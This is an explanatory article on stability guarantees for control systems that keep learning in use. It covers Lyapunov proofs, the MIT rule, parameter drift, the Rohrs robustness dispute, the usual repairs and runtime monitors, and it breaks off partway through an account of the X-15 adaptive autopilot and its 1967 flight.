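# Runtime stability guarantees for AI systems that keep learning after deployment

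## What a stability guarantee says and how a Lyapunov function proves it

A stability guarantee is a mathematical proof that a running system will settle where its designers want it, or will at least stay within a known distance of that point. The main method for such proofs comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who defended his thesis on the stability of motion in 1892. The thesis drew little attention for decades, until engineers found during the Cold War that the method worked on aerospace guidance systems that other methods could not treat. It is now standard for controllers, the parts of machines that read the sensors and choose the next action.

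The makers of a fixed controller can test it before release, and people then use the same controller that passed. A system that learns in use changes its own settings as data come in, so after every update it is, strictly speaking, a new system that the earlier tests didn't cover. Its makers can repeat the tests if updates come once a month, but not if they come a hundred times a second. The proof then has to be about the update rule and cover every version that the rule could produce.

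One way to avoid the problem is to finish the learning before the system is deployed. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of research that combines machine learning with control, with a focus on this offline setting. Adaptive control, an older field, addresses the harder case of controllers that adjust their own parameters while they run. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) covers seven decades of that work.

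### States, equilibria and kinds of stability

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the rule the system follows, determines what happens next. A pendulum's state is its angle and speed. If $x_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $f$ is the rule, then $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$. An equilibrium is a state the system stays in once it is there, such as the pendulum hanging straight down at rest.

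An equilibrium is stable if a system that starts close to it stays close to it forever. More exactly, for every distance $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a distance $\delta > 0$ such that a system that starts within $\delta$ of the equilibrium stays within $\varepsilon$ of it. A frictionless pendulum hanging at rest is in a stable equilibrium because a small push causes only a small swing, although the swing never dies out. With friction, the pendulum also returns to rest. The equilibrium is then asymptotically stable, which means that it is stable and that a system that starts nearby eventually converges to it.

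The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system returns to the equilibrium. For a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl, this region is the inside of the bowl. An invariant set is a set of states the system cannot leave once inside. For example, if a system halves a number at each step, the numbers between −1 and 1 form an invariant set.

Wind, sensor noise and modelling errors push real machines about all the time, so an exact return is usually too much to ask. A system is ultimately bounded if it is sure to end up and stay within a known distance of the target, though it may never reach it, like a room that a thermostat holds within a degree of 20 °C. Input-to-state stability ties that distance to the size of the pushes. In the form that Schoellig and colleagues give, with the equilibrium at zero and a push $w_t$ at each step,

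$$\|x_t\| \le \beta(\|x_0\|, t) + \gamma\big(\max_{s<t} \|w_s\|\big).$$

The first term is the remaining effect of the bad start, and it shrinks to zero over time. The second is zero when there are no pushes and grows with the size of the largest push. For the rule $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + w_t$ with pushes of at most 1, the state ends up within 2 of zero, and halving the pushes halves that distance. *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (2024) calls this the dominant notion of stability in nonlinear control.

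### Lyapunov's direct method

A Lyapunov function $V$ is a number computed from the state that is zero at the desired state, positive elsewhere, and never rises as the system runs. Energy in a pendulum with friction is the usual picture, but $V$ need not be a physical quantity. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, state the theorem for systems that move in steps. Let $V$ be continuous, with $V(0)=0$ and $V(x)>0$ for every other state in some region around the equilibrium. If

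$$V(f(x)) - V(x) \le 0$$

everywhere in the region, the equilibrium is stable. If the difference is strictly negative everywhere except at the equilibrium itself, it is asymptotically stable.

The proof of the first half is short. Pick the distance $\varepsilon$ that the state must not exceed. On the sphere at that distance $V$ has a smallest value, and this value is above zero. Start close enough to the equilibrium that $V$ lies below it. Since $V$ never rises, the state can never get to the sphere. (In discrete time a state might jump clean over the sphere in one step. Continuity of $f$ rules this out in a small enough neighbourhood.)

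The function $V(x) = x^2$ shows that zero is asymptotically stable under the rule $x_{t+1} = x_t - x_t^3/2$. One step multiplies $V$ by $(1 - x^2/2)^2$, which is below 1 exactly when $x$ is nonzero and lies between −2 and 2. Every start between −2 and 2 therefore leads to zero. From exactly 2 the state alternates between 2 and −2 forever, and from 2.1 its magnitude grows without bound. The proof works without a formula for $x_t$ at step 1,000, and no convenient one exists. Solving the equations would mean following every possible start through all future time. Engineers like Lyapunov's method because they only have to check a single step from each state, since if no single step raises $V$, no sequence of steps can.

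Using this method requires finding $V$. This is routine for linear systems, $x_{t+1} = Ax_t$. One chooses a matrix $Q$ with $x^\top Q x > 0$ for every nonzero $x$ and solves $A^\top P A - P = -Q$ for $P$. If the system is asymptotically stable, $V(x) = x^\top P x$ is then a Lyapunov function. There is no general method for nonlinear systems. Bof and colleagues prove that a Lyapunov function exists whenever the state shrinks exponentially fast, but their construction adds up squared distances along the system's future path, so it needs the solution that the method was meant to avoid. Some researchers now train neural networks to search for $V$ instead.

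### Two states in one loop

In a system with a learning controller, the machine's state and the controller's learned parameters change together. Annaswamy and Fradkov write the typical design as a pair of equations. One computes the action from the learned parameters and the available data, and the other updates the parameters using the same data. Because the actions affect the machine that produces those data, a bad parameter leads to bad behaviour, which then supplies the data for the next update.

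Ordinary online learning, in which a program updates its predictions as data stream in, mostly avoids this loop. Gibson and Acharya (2025) point out in *Regret Analysis* that its inputs do not depend on the learner's last estimate, so it is reasonable to assume that they stay within limits. In adaptive control, one has to prove that the inputs stay within limits.

A guarantee about one of the two states need not cover the other. Gibson and Acharya give a compact example, a learner that predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs $\phi_t$ whose true weights $\theta_*$ it does not know. Let $\hat\theta_t$ be its current weights, $e_t$ its prediction error, and $V_t = \|\hat\theta_t - \theta_*\|^2$. After one gradient step of size $\eta_t$,

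$$V_{t+1} - V_t = -\eta_t\, e_t^2\,\big(2 - \eta_t \|\phi_t\|^2\big).$$

If the step size shrinks for large inputs, so that $\eta_t\|\phi_t\|^2$ stays below 2 by a fixed margin, $V$ falls whenever there is an error. Because $V$ cannot fall below zero, the squared errors have a finite sum when the inputs are bounded, so the error goes to zero.

The weights may not converge to their true values. Suppose the true weights are 3 and 1, and the two inputs are always 1 and 1. A learner that starts with weights of 0 and 0 ends at 2 and 2, and correctly predicts 4 every time. $V$ falls from 10 to 2 and stays there. If the inputs later change to 1 and 0, the learner predicts 2, but the correct value is 3. The theory needs persistent excitation to rule this out, meaning that the inputs must vary enough, for long enough, to determine the true values. Learned parameters can also grow slowly while visible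 performance still looks good, a problem engineers call parameter drift.

This $V$ contains $\theta_*$, which nobody knows, so it can be used in a proof but can't be computed to monitor the system while it runs.

### Stable, safe, convergent, low regret

In control engineering, a system is safe if it never enters a bad state. This differs from stability. A drone that swings two metres wide before it settles on its path may be asymptotically stable, but it will hit a wall one metre from that path. A cleaning robot that wanders round a closed room forever is safe even though it never settles. Safety also depends on where the system will go next. A car at full speed five metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time. Schoellig and colleagues therefore base safety on invariant sets. A system that starts in an invariant set never leaves it, so it stays safe if the set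 contains no bad state. The states where a Lyapunov function $V$ is below some level form an invariant set, provided the whole set lies where the condition on $V$ holds.

Convergence means that the system reaches the target in the limit. Ultimate boundedness is a weaker guarantee. Convergence alone does not imply stability, because some systems return to the target from every nearby starting point but move far away from it first.

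Regret is the measure that machine learning researchers tend to prefer. It is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single fixed choice, picked in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\hat\theta_t) - \min_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\theta).$$

Low regret usually means that this total grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average goes to zero. But the average can be low even when early losses are large. If the best fixed choice loses nothing, and a learner loses 1,000 on each of its first ten steps and nothing afterwards, its average regret after a million steps is 0.01. In a physical machine, those ten steps may be the only ones that matter. The algorithm in *Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees* (2023) picks among candidate controllers, some of which are unstable. It does almost as well as the good ones in the long run, but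 the state may grow exponentially if it tries several unstable ones in a row. However, *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) shows that for linear systems with linear feedback and suitable bounds on the costs, a limit on how fast regret grows guarantees asymptotic stability.

### A learner that follows a moving target

Suppose a learner has one parameter $x_t$, and the best value $c_t$ moves by at most 0.01 per step. The loss is $(x_t - c_t)^2/2$, and the learner uses gradient descent, which moves the parameter downhill on the loss, with step size 0.1. Each update then removes a tenth of the gap $d_t = x_t - c_t$, after which the target may move away again:

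$$|d_{t+1}| \le 0.9\,|d_t| + 0.01.$$

The gap stops shrinking at 0.1, where a tenth of it equals 0.01. From a starting gap of 1, the worst case is about 0.41 after ten steps and just under 0.105 after fifty. Outside the band from −0.1 to 0.1, the size of the gap falls at every step, as a Lyapunov function would. Inside the band it may rise, but never beyond 0.1. So the band is an invariant set and the learner is ultimately bounded.

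The learner does not converge, however long it runs. If the target moves steadily in one direction, the gap approaches 0.1 and stays there. Hadiji, Sachs and Guzmán (2024), in *Tracking solutions of time-varying variational inequalities*, use this steady drift to show that their general bound on the error cannot be improved. Regret instead compares the learner with the best fixed choice. Over 1,000 steps of steady drift, the target travels a distance of 10, and the best fixed choice, in the middle, has an average squared distance from it of about 8.3. A learner that has settled at a gap of 0.1 has an average squared distance of 0.01, so its regret is far below zero even though it has never reached the target.

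The usual methods for achieving low regret would do harm here. Gibson and Acharya note that these methods shrink the step size over time, typically like $1/\sqrt{t}$. The lag behind a steadily moving target is roughly 0.01 divided by the step size, so by step 10,000, when the step size has fallen to 0.01, the lag is about 1 and growing.

Random noise in the data pulls the other way. Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, bound the expected squared gap, up to a constant factor, by

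$$e^{-\gamma\mu t/2}\,\|d_0\|^2 + \frac{\Delta^2}{\gamma^2\mu^2} + \frac{\sigma^2\gamma}{\mu},$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size, $\mu$ the curvature of the loss, $\Delta$ the movement of the target per step and $\sigma$ the size of the noise. With the numbers above ($\gamma = 0.1$, $\mu = 1$, $\Delta = 0.01$) the middle term is 0.01, the square of 0.1. A larger step reduces the lag and lets in more noise. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) arrives at the same split into start, noise and movement, and its formula for the best step size requires knowing how noisy the data are and how much the target moves. An operator may well know neither in advance.

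The example needs both of its assumptions. Hadiji and colleagues show that if the target's movement is unlimited, then for any algorithm, some sequence of targets keeps it from ever catching up. The other assumption, that every update shrinks the gap, can fail even when the target stands still. They alternate the loss between $x^2/2$ and $4x^2$, which are both minimized at $x = 0$. With step size 0.5, the first loss halves the gap and the second multiplies it by −3, so the gap grows by half every two steps and the learner diverges. With step size 1, the first loss takes the learner to zero in one step. Lowering the learning rate from 1 to 0.5, a natural response when training looks unstable, would therefore make the learner diverge.

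### Proofs before release and checks while running

All the arguments so far are design-time proofs, which are made before the system runs and cover every state and disturbance the assumptions allow. A runtime check monitors the system as it operates, so it covers only what actually happens. *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) contrasts runtime checking with model checking, an exhaustive computer search through all the behaviours of a model, and rates the guarantees of runtime checking as weaker overall for this reason.

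Design-time proofs are limited because they apply to a model of the system, which the real system may not match. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) combines such a proof with runtime monitoring. The proof shows that the modelled car never collides, and a monitor compares the real car with the model as it drives. The proof applies to the real car only while the two agree, so a fallback controller takes over when they differ.

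Some properties, such as "the system converges eventually", cannot be monitored for violations because no finite record can refute them, whereas a single reading is enough to refute "the gap is below 0.1". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that not every verified property is directly monitorable and that monitors alone do not provide runtime assurance. Something also has to act on the alarm. Monitors are software, so they can be wrong too. NASA uses a monitoring language called Copilot on experimental drones and rovers, and in safety-critical uses the monitors form part of the safety case, the documented argument that a vehicle is ready for its mission. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents a tool that automates the proof that a compiled Copilot monitor is correct.

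Guarantees for learning systems take very different forms, and five questions make them comparable. For the moving target the answers are short.

1. What may change? The learner's one parameter and the position of the target.
2. What quantity is bounded? The gap between them, in the end by 0.1.
3. On which assumptions? The target moves at most 0.01 per step, every update removes at least a tenth of the gap, and there is no noise.
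4. Who checks them at runtime? Nobody, unless someone adds a monitor. Here that would be cheap, because the gradient equals the gap: a reading above 0.9 times the previous one plus 0.01 means that an assumption has failed.
5. What happens if one fails? If the target jumps once by 5 and then behaves, the gap is back below 0.2 within 38 steps. If updates stop shrinking the gap, there is no bound at all.

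## A controller that learns one unknown number

### The MIT rule

The simplest learning controller adjusts one number, its gain, which sets how strongly it reacts to what it measures. Engineers in the 1950s wanted such controllers for fast aircraft, because a gain that works at one speed and altitude can be wrong at another. In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues at MIT proposed a method that became known as the MIT rule. A reference model, which is a simulation of the response the designers want, runs beside the real machine (control engineers call the machine the plant). The difference between the two outputs is the tracking error $e$. The rule moves the gain $\theta$ downhill on the squared error, and a constant $\gamma$ sets the speed:

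$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\gamma\, e\, \frac{\partial e}{\partial \theta}.$$

This is gradient descent running continuously on live data. Annaswamy and Fradkov write that the idea still pervades adaptive control. But the rule can become unstable if the lag between the error and the adjustment is long enough. The gradient gives the right direction for $\theta$ if $\theta$ stays fixed while the plant responds, but a learner that keeps changing $\theta$ in the meantime is correcting out-of-date errors.

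A small example shows how this goes wrong. Let the plant follow $\ddot y + \dot y + y = \theta r$, where $r$ is a steady command, and let the reference model be the same equation with $\theta = 1$. Once the model has settled at $r$, the gradient is about $r$, and the rule becomes $d\theta/dt = -\gamma r e$. Putting the two equations together gives

$$\dddot e + \ddot e + \dot e + \gamma r^2 e = 0,$$

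whose solutions die out only if $\gamma r^2 < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a command of 3 gives 0.9 and the learner settles. A command of 4 gives 1.6, and the error swings ever more widely. An engineer who had tested commands up to 3 would have approved this controller.

Some engineers of the time did much less than that. Åström (2018), in *Adaptive Control*, calls this period the brave era: "Develop an idea, hack a system and fly it!" He lists the 1967 crash of an X-15 rocket plane among the events that followed.

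### A learning rule built from a Lyapunov function

In the 1960s several researchers reversed the order of design by choosing a Lyapunov function first and then looking for a learning rule that would make it decrease.

Let the plant be $dx/dt = ax + u$, where $a$ is an unknown constant and $u$ is the control. If $a$ is positive, a nonzero state grows without bound when $u = 0$. The controller applies $u = -kx + r$ and learns $k$. The reference model is $dx_m/dt = -m x_m + r$, where the designer picks the decay rate $m > 0$. If $k$ equaled $a + m$, the plant and the model would follow the same equation. The ideal gain is therefore $a + m$, which is unknown because $a$ is unknown.

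Write $e = x - x_m$ for the tracking error and $q = k - (a+m)$ for the gain error. Subtracting the model from the plant gives

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -m e - q x.$$

The first term shrinks the error, and the second is the harm that a wrong gain does. Now take

$$V = \frac{e^2}{2} + \frac{q^2}{2g}, \qquad g > 0.$$

It is zero when both errors are zero and positive otherwise. Since $a$ and $m$ are constant, $q$ changes exactly as fast as $k$ does, so

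$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -m e^2 - q e x + \frac{q}{g}\frac{dk}{dt}.$$

The middle term is the troublesome one. It can have either sign, and it contains the unknown $q$. But the designer is free to choose $dk/dt$, and the choice

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = g\, e\, x$$

cancels it, which leaves $dV/dt = -m e^2$. The rule uses only $e$ and $x$, which sensors can supply, and not the unknown $q$. Annaswamy and Fradkov remark that the MIT rule, seen from here, used part of a Lyapunov function, because its cost counted the tracking error and left out the parameter error.

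$V$ never rises, so $e$ and $q$ stay bounded. If the command $r$ is bounded, then $x_m$ and $x$ are too, and so is the rate at which $e$ changes. The total of $m e^2$ over all time is also finite, as the sum of squared errors was in Gibson and Acharya's example. If the error kept returning to some size $h > 0$, each return would add at least a fixed amount to that total, because the error's rate of change is bounded, and the total would be infinite. The error must therefore converge to zero.

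The proof holds however wrong the first guess is and however unstable the plant is. But it assumes that $a$ stays constant, that the control acts on $x$ at once and in a known direction, and that nothing else pushes $x$. The algebra is harder for plants with more unknowns, and *Classical Pole Placement Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) dates the first general proofs to around 1980.

### Right behaviour with the wrong gain

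$V$ stops falling as soon as $e$ is zero, whatever the value of $q$. Suppose $a = 1$, $m = 1$, $g = 1$ and there is no command, so the ideal gain is 2 and the target is $x = 0$. If the system starts at $x = 1$ with $k = 0$, the state first grows, because the plant is unstable and the gain is too weak, and the growing state drives $k$ up. For this system $x^2 + (k-1)^2$ never changes, so the path is an arc of a circle. It ends at $x = 0$ and $k = 1 + \sqrt 2$, or about 2.41. Starting at $x = 3$ instead gives a final $k$ of about 4.16. Both controllers bring the state to its target, but neither reaches the ideal gain, because $k$ stops changing once the state is zero.

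A steady command that is not zero would cure this. If $e$ has settled at zero while $x$ has not, the equation for $de/dt$ leaves $qx = 0$, so $q$ must be zero. Persistent excitation makes the idea exact for any number of parameters. If $\phi(t)$ is the list of signals that the learned parameters multiply, there must be a window length $T$ and a number $\alpha > 0$ such that

$$\int_t^{t+T} \phi(s)\,\phi(s)^\top ds \;\ge\; \alpha I \quad \text{for every } t.$$

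The condition requires the signals within every window to point in every direction by at least a minimum amount. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) describes this condition as necessary and sufficient for the parameters to converge. A constant signal is enough for one parameter, and a sinusoid for two.

Excitation requires disturbing the plant, which can conflict with keeping it stable. The Soviet engineer Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 under the name dual control. A controller that knows too little should probe to learn and be cautious to stay stable, but more probing means less caution. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, most of the field has put stability first and left learning the true parameters for later. The error goes to zero either way, but without the true parameters, the gain can still move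 in response to effects the proof doesn't cover.

### A constant push

Take $a = 0$, $r = 0$, $g = 1$ and a target of zero, and add a constant disturbance of 1, such as a steady wind. The system is now

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -kx + 1, \qquad \frac{dk}{dt} = x^2.$$

For a given gain $k$, the state settles near $1/k$, where the control balances the push. The state never reaches zero, so $x^2$ is always positive and $k$ always rises. Substituting $1/k$ for $x$ gives $dk/dt \approx 1/k^2$, so $k \approx (3t)^{1/3}$. Between 100 and 1,000 seconds, the gain rises from 6.7 to 14.4 and the error falls from 0.15 to 0.07, so a plot of the error shows the controller steadily improving.

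With the disturbance, the Lyapunov function $V$ changes at the rate $-m e^2 + e$, which is positive whenever the error $e$ lies between 0 and $1/m$. So $V$ rises once the controller performs well. Nearly all of the rise is in the gain error, which nobody can measure, and this growth is called parameter drift.

In this idealized plant drift does no damage, because a higher gain only makes the loop stiffer. Real actuators take time to respond, though. Suppose this one has two lags of 0.1 seconds each that the designer left out of the model. For a fixed gain the loop then obeys

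$$0.01\,s^3 + 0.2\,s^2 + s + k = 0,$$

where a root $s$ with a positive real part means a growing oscillation. Such roots appear when $k$ passes 20. The drifting gain gets there after about 2,700 seconds, when the error stands at 0.05 and has never looked better. Then the state begins to swing about once every 0.6 seconds. The swings make $x^2$ larger, which raises $k$ faster, and since $x^2$ is never negative, the rule has no way of bringing the gain back down.

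### The Rohrs counterexample

Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT, found this kind of failure in the published algorithms. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues argued that it affected every adaptive algorithm they had examined. Their full journal paper, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), gives the simulations.

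The designer believes that the plant is $dy/dt = -y + 2u$. The real plant also contains the factor $229/(s^2+30s+229)$, which behaves much like two extra lags of 0.07 seconds. The reference model has a decay rate of 3. The controller learns two numbers, one that multiplies the output and one that multiplies the command. Their ideal values for the believed plant are −1 and 1.5, and they start at −0.65 and 1.14, where the true loop is stable. Both learning gains are 1. Rohrs and colleagues then varied the command and the disturbance added to the measured output:

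| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable within about 20 s |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable within about 70 s |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, parameters drift, unstable within about 560 s |
| 0 | constant 3 | the same, within about 1,120 s |

At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's response lags the input by half a cycle, so every correction arrives after the error has changed sign and makes it worse. Changing the learned parameters also contributed to the instability, because in the first run the loop became unstable while they were still at values that would have been stable if held fixed.

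The slower failures are drift. The learning rule multiplies the error by a measured signal and adds up the result over time. If both contain a sinusoid of the same frequency, their product generally has a non-zero average, so the sum grows without limit. A disturbance in the measured output enters both the error and the signal, so its frequency hardly matters. Making the disturbance smaller delays instability but does not prevent it. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability grows with the inverse square of the disturbance that remains in the output. In the one-parameter example, halving the push from 1 to 0.5 likewise makes the gain take four times as long to reach 20, almost three hours.

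None of this contradicts the stability proofs, which require the designer to know the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of integrations between input and output. Every unmodelled lag adds to that number. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) point out that very small stray lags are enough to violate a key condition of the proofs. They also call the slow instability a new phenomenon, unknown in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

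### The dispute

The 1982 paper concluded that none of the algorithms could be used with confidence in practice, and that they were very likely to become unstable. Adaptive controllers were already running in industry, and the claim caused arguments at conferences for years. The journal printed the 1985 version with a note about the discussion it had caused and a commentary by Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in the field.

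Åström accepted the simulations but disputed the explanation. He argued that in the runs with a constant command, the controller adjusts two parameters using a signal that can determine only one. A curve of parameter pairs fits the data equally well, and a disturbance can push the parameters along that curve until the loop fails. A command with a large enough sinusoid at a low enough frequency would determine both parameters. If the designer cannot choose the command, the controller can follow what he called the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data" by monitoring the excitation and either adding a test signal or stopping learning when the data are poor.

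Rohrs and colleagues answered this in the same paper. The sinusoid at 16.1 radians per second counts as excitation by the usual definition, yet it made the loop unstable. The excitation therefore has to be at low frequencies, where the model is accurate, and strong enough to outweigh everything else. They described this requirement as one side of "a delicate engineering tradeoff".

A steady command in the one-parameter example shows that they were right about the tradeoff. With $m = 1$ and a push of 1, the gain now settles where the plant's output matches the model's, at

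$$k = 1 + \frac{1}{r}.$$

A command of 1 holds the gain at 2 and the error at zero. The ideal gain is 1, so the push has biased the learner's estimate. Åström derives this bias for a similar one-parameter system in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*. A command of 0.05 would put the gain at 21, beyond the limit. A command of 3 also fails, because it makes the learning so fast that the two actuator lags cause it to oscillate, much as in the MIT rule. Lowering $g$ would help but would also slow the learning.

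By 1985 the two camps were close enough to publish a joint report, Rohrs, Stein and Åström (1985), *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control*. The later paper by Rohrs and colleagues is also milder than the first, allowing the use of existing algorithms when other means ensure stable control, such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

### Four repairs and what they cost

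Excitation changes the data, while the other standard repairs change the learning rule. In the one-parameter example with a push of 1, each of these rule changes can keep the gain below 20. The last column shows what happens if the push is twice as strong as the designer expected.

| Repair | Setting | Push of 1 | Push of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | gain passes 20 after 2,700 s | after 670 s |
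| dead zone | no learning while the error is below 0.1 | gain 10, error 0.1 | gain reaches 20 |
| leakage | $dk/dt = x^2 - 0.001k$ | gain 10, error 0.1 | gain 16, error 0.13 |
| projection | gain may not exceed 15 | gain 15, error 0.07 | gain 15, error 0.13 |
| excitation | steady command of 1 | gain 2, error 0 | gain 3, error 0 |

A dead zone switches learning off while the error is small enough that the disturbance alone could have caused it. The designer therefore has to know how large the disturbance can get. If the estimate is too low, the gain still drifts, as in the last column. Sane, Bernstein and Sussmann note a second drawback in *Lyapunov-Based Output-Feedback Adaptive Stabilization of Minimum Phase Second-Order Systems*. The error may stay at the edge of the dead zone even if no disturbance ever comes.

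Leakage steadily pulls the gain back towards zero. It keeps the gain finite without needing a bound on the disturbance, but the gain can still exceed 20. With a leakage of 0.001, a disturbance of 2.9 is enough to cross that limit. Leakage also causes a problem in calm conditions if the plant is unstable. Once the state has gone to zero, nothing offsets the leakage, so the gain falls until it can no longer hold the plant. Sane and colleagues describe the resulting bursts.

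The unstable plant from earlier, with $a = 1$, gives an idea of their size. Its gain reaches 2.41 within seconds and $x$ goes to practically zero. Leakage then takes the gain below 1 after about 880 seconds. By then the state is so small that it takes until about 2,100 seconds to grow back, and it jumps to roughly 0.7 before the gain recovers. Noise would set off the burst sooner and make it smaller. For more than half an hour, the controller appears to work perfectly while it loses the gain it had learned. A variant scales the leak by the size of the error, so the leak stops when the error reaches zero. Sane and colleagues note that this introduces new equilibria. In this example, the system can settle with a small permanent error.

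Projection puts hard limits on the gain. The designer must know a range that contains a good gain and excludes the dangerous ones, which requires some knowledge of the unmodelled part. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) applied projection to Rohrs' plant, with one learned parameter instead of two. The true loop becomes unstable when that parameter exceeds about 17 in magnitude, so they set the limit at 16.7. They proved that every signal then stays bounded for any bounded command and any starting point within the limits.

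In the simulation with the command that destroyed the original loop, the parameter drifted for 1,377 seconds before projection stopped it in the boundary region, just short of the edge, where it stayed for the rest of the run. Without that limit, everything diverged. With a constant command of 10, the system never settled, and the parameter repeatedly left the boundary region and returned.

A proved bound can also be too large to be useful in practice. For the command in the counterexample and a learning gain of 1, the constants that Hussain and colleagues compute give a proved error bound above a billion, even though the command is never larger than about 2. The theorem rules out divergence, as intended, but an operator could not use that bound to decide whether the machine is safe to stand next to.

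Gaudio and colleagues show that all three changes to the rule have counterparts in machine learning by writing the formulas side by side. Leakage has the same form as ridge regularization, a penalty on large weights. Projection corresponds to projected gradient descent, and the dead zone resembles early stopping, although a dead zone lets learning resume when the error grows again. The stability results don't carry over with the formulas, because the proofs need an equation for the plant, like $dx/dt = ax + u$, and a language model has no such equation.

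Newer designs require less advance knowledge. In *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients*, Karafyllis and Krstic (2025) review the older repairs and find that, when the bounds on the disturbance and the parameters are both unknown, none of them both prevents drift and brings the state within a distance the designer chooses. Their own scheme does both. It combines a dead zone with nonlinear damping, a control term that grows steeply with the state, and it adapts a single gain. The designer needs to know only the sign of the control's effect. But the theorem assumes that the control acts directly on the plant, at the point where the disturbance enters, so it would not cover the two unmodeled actuator lags. Sane and colleagues also prove that their controller drives the measured output to zero under unknown bounded disturbances, but they too assume that the designer knows the plant's order and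 relative degree. Rohrs' problem combined a disturbance with unmodeled lags, and the disturbance has proved easier to handle.

Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Control*, recommend making the underlying fixed controller tolerant of modelling errors before adding adaptation. This widens the range of gains over which the loop stays stable, but cannot make that range infinite.

### What a monitor would have to watch

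The learning rule in the one-parameter example does not check whether its assumptions hold. An alarm on the tracking error, the obvious monitor, would stay silent for the full 2,700 seconds and go off only when the loop was already failing. An alarm on the gain would give earlier warning and need no extra measurement, since the controller already computes $k$. Set at 15, it would go off after 1,125 seconds, leaving about 25 minutes to stop the learning or switch to a fixed backup controller. But an engineer who did not know about the actuator lags would have no reason to set it at 15 rather than 150.

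## Self-adjusting flight control on the X-15 and NASA's moon rocket

An engineer who doesn't know the gain at which a control loop becomes unstable can design the controller to detect that limit in flight. The MH-96, an autopilot that Minneapolis-Honeywell built around 1960, raised its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate, then lowered it. Nobody had proved that the autopilot was stable, but it flew 65 times on the third X-15, one of three rocket planes in a US research programme that ran from 1959 to 1968.

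### Searching for the edge of instability

The X-15 was released from a B-52 bomber at about 45,000 feet, and its highest flights took it above nearly all the atmosphere. Its tail surfaces had almost no air to push against there, so small rockets steered it. A few minutes later it was back in dense air at several times the speed of sound, and a control gain that had suited the thin air was far too high. Engineers usually solve this problem by measuring airspeed and altitude and looking up the right gain. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the X-15's MH-96 controller needed neither those measurements nor accurate knowledge of the aerodynamics.

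The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation, a reference model turned the command into the desired response, and the autopilot multiplied the tracking error by its gain. With a high enough gain, the aircraft follows the model almost regardless of its own aerodynamics, so the designers wanted the highest gain that was still stable, which they called the critical gain. To find it, the autopilot filtered its own output $\delta$ to the frequencies where instability would first appear. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the signal that drove the gain as

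$$y = |G\delta| - k_{\text{set}},$$

where $G$ is the filter and $k_{\text{set}}$ is the size of oscillation that the designers would tolerate. The gain rose while $y$ was negative and fell while it was positive.

Pilots liked the result, especially outside the atmosphere and on re-entry. Technicians once coated one horizontal stabilizer with half an inch of experimental material and left the other bare, but the handling did not change.

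Oscillation in the chosen band was an unreliable sign of the critical gain. Turbulence, sharp stick movements and electrical noise all lowered the gain even when the system was stable. Slack in the control linkages could keep the gain too high. The gain reached its maximum in thin air, and as the control surfaces became more effective during descent, the slack absorbed small oscillations. The gain then stayed above critical until a larger disturbance occurred. Large commands could also hide an oscillation by driving the electronics to their limits, so that no signal in the band got through and the gain rose further.

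The X-15's tail surfaces could move at no more than 26 degrees per second. At one cycle per second, that allows a smooth swing of about 4 degrees to either side. If the autopilot commands a larger swing at that frequency, the surface falls behind the command, and the extra lag can keep the oscillation going. Engineers call such a self-sustaining oscillation a limit cycle. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so an oscillation in pitch could use up the movement available for roll. NASA reports two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason.

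### The flight of 15 November 1967

The pilot on the 65th flight was Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force. A pod on the right wingtip carried an experiment with a commercial electric motor. The experiment had caused no trouble at lower altitudes, and the team assumed it would be safe higher up (NASA, 2015). Barshi, Statler and Orr give the sequence of events to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

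One minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, the motor began to arc. The electrical noise lasted nearly three minutes, during which Adams had no reliable control. Warning lights came on for the computer that supplied his flight data. He then switched the attitude indicator, his main instrument, to a second mode that pilots used only occasionally. The indicator had no marking to show which mode was on. While rocking the wings for an experiment, he banked further than planned, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right.

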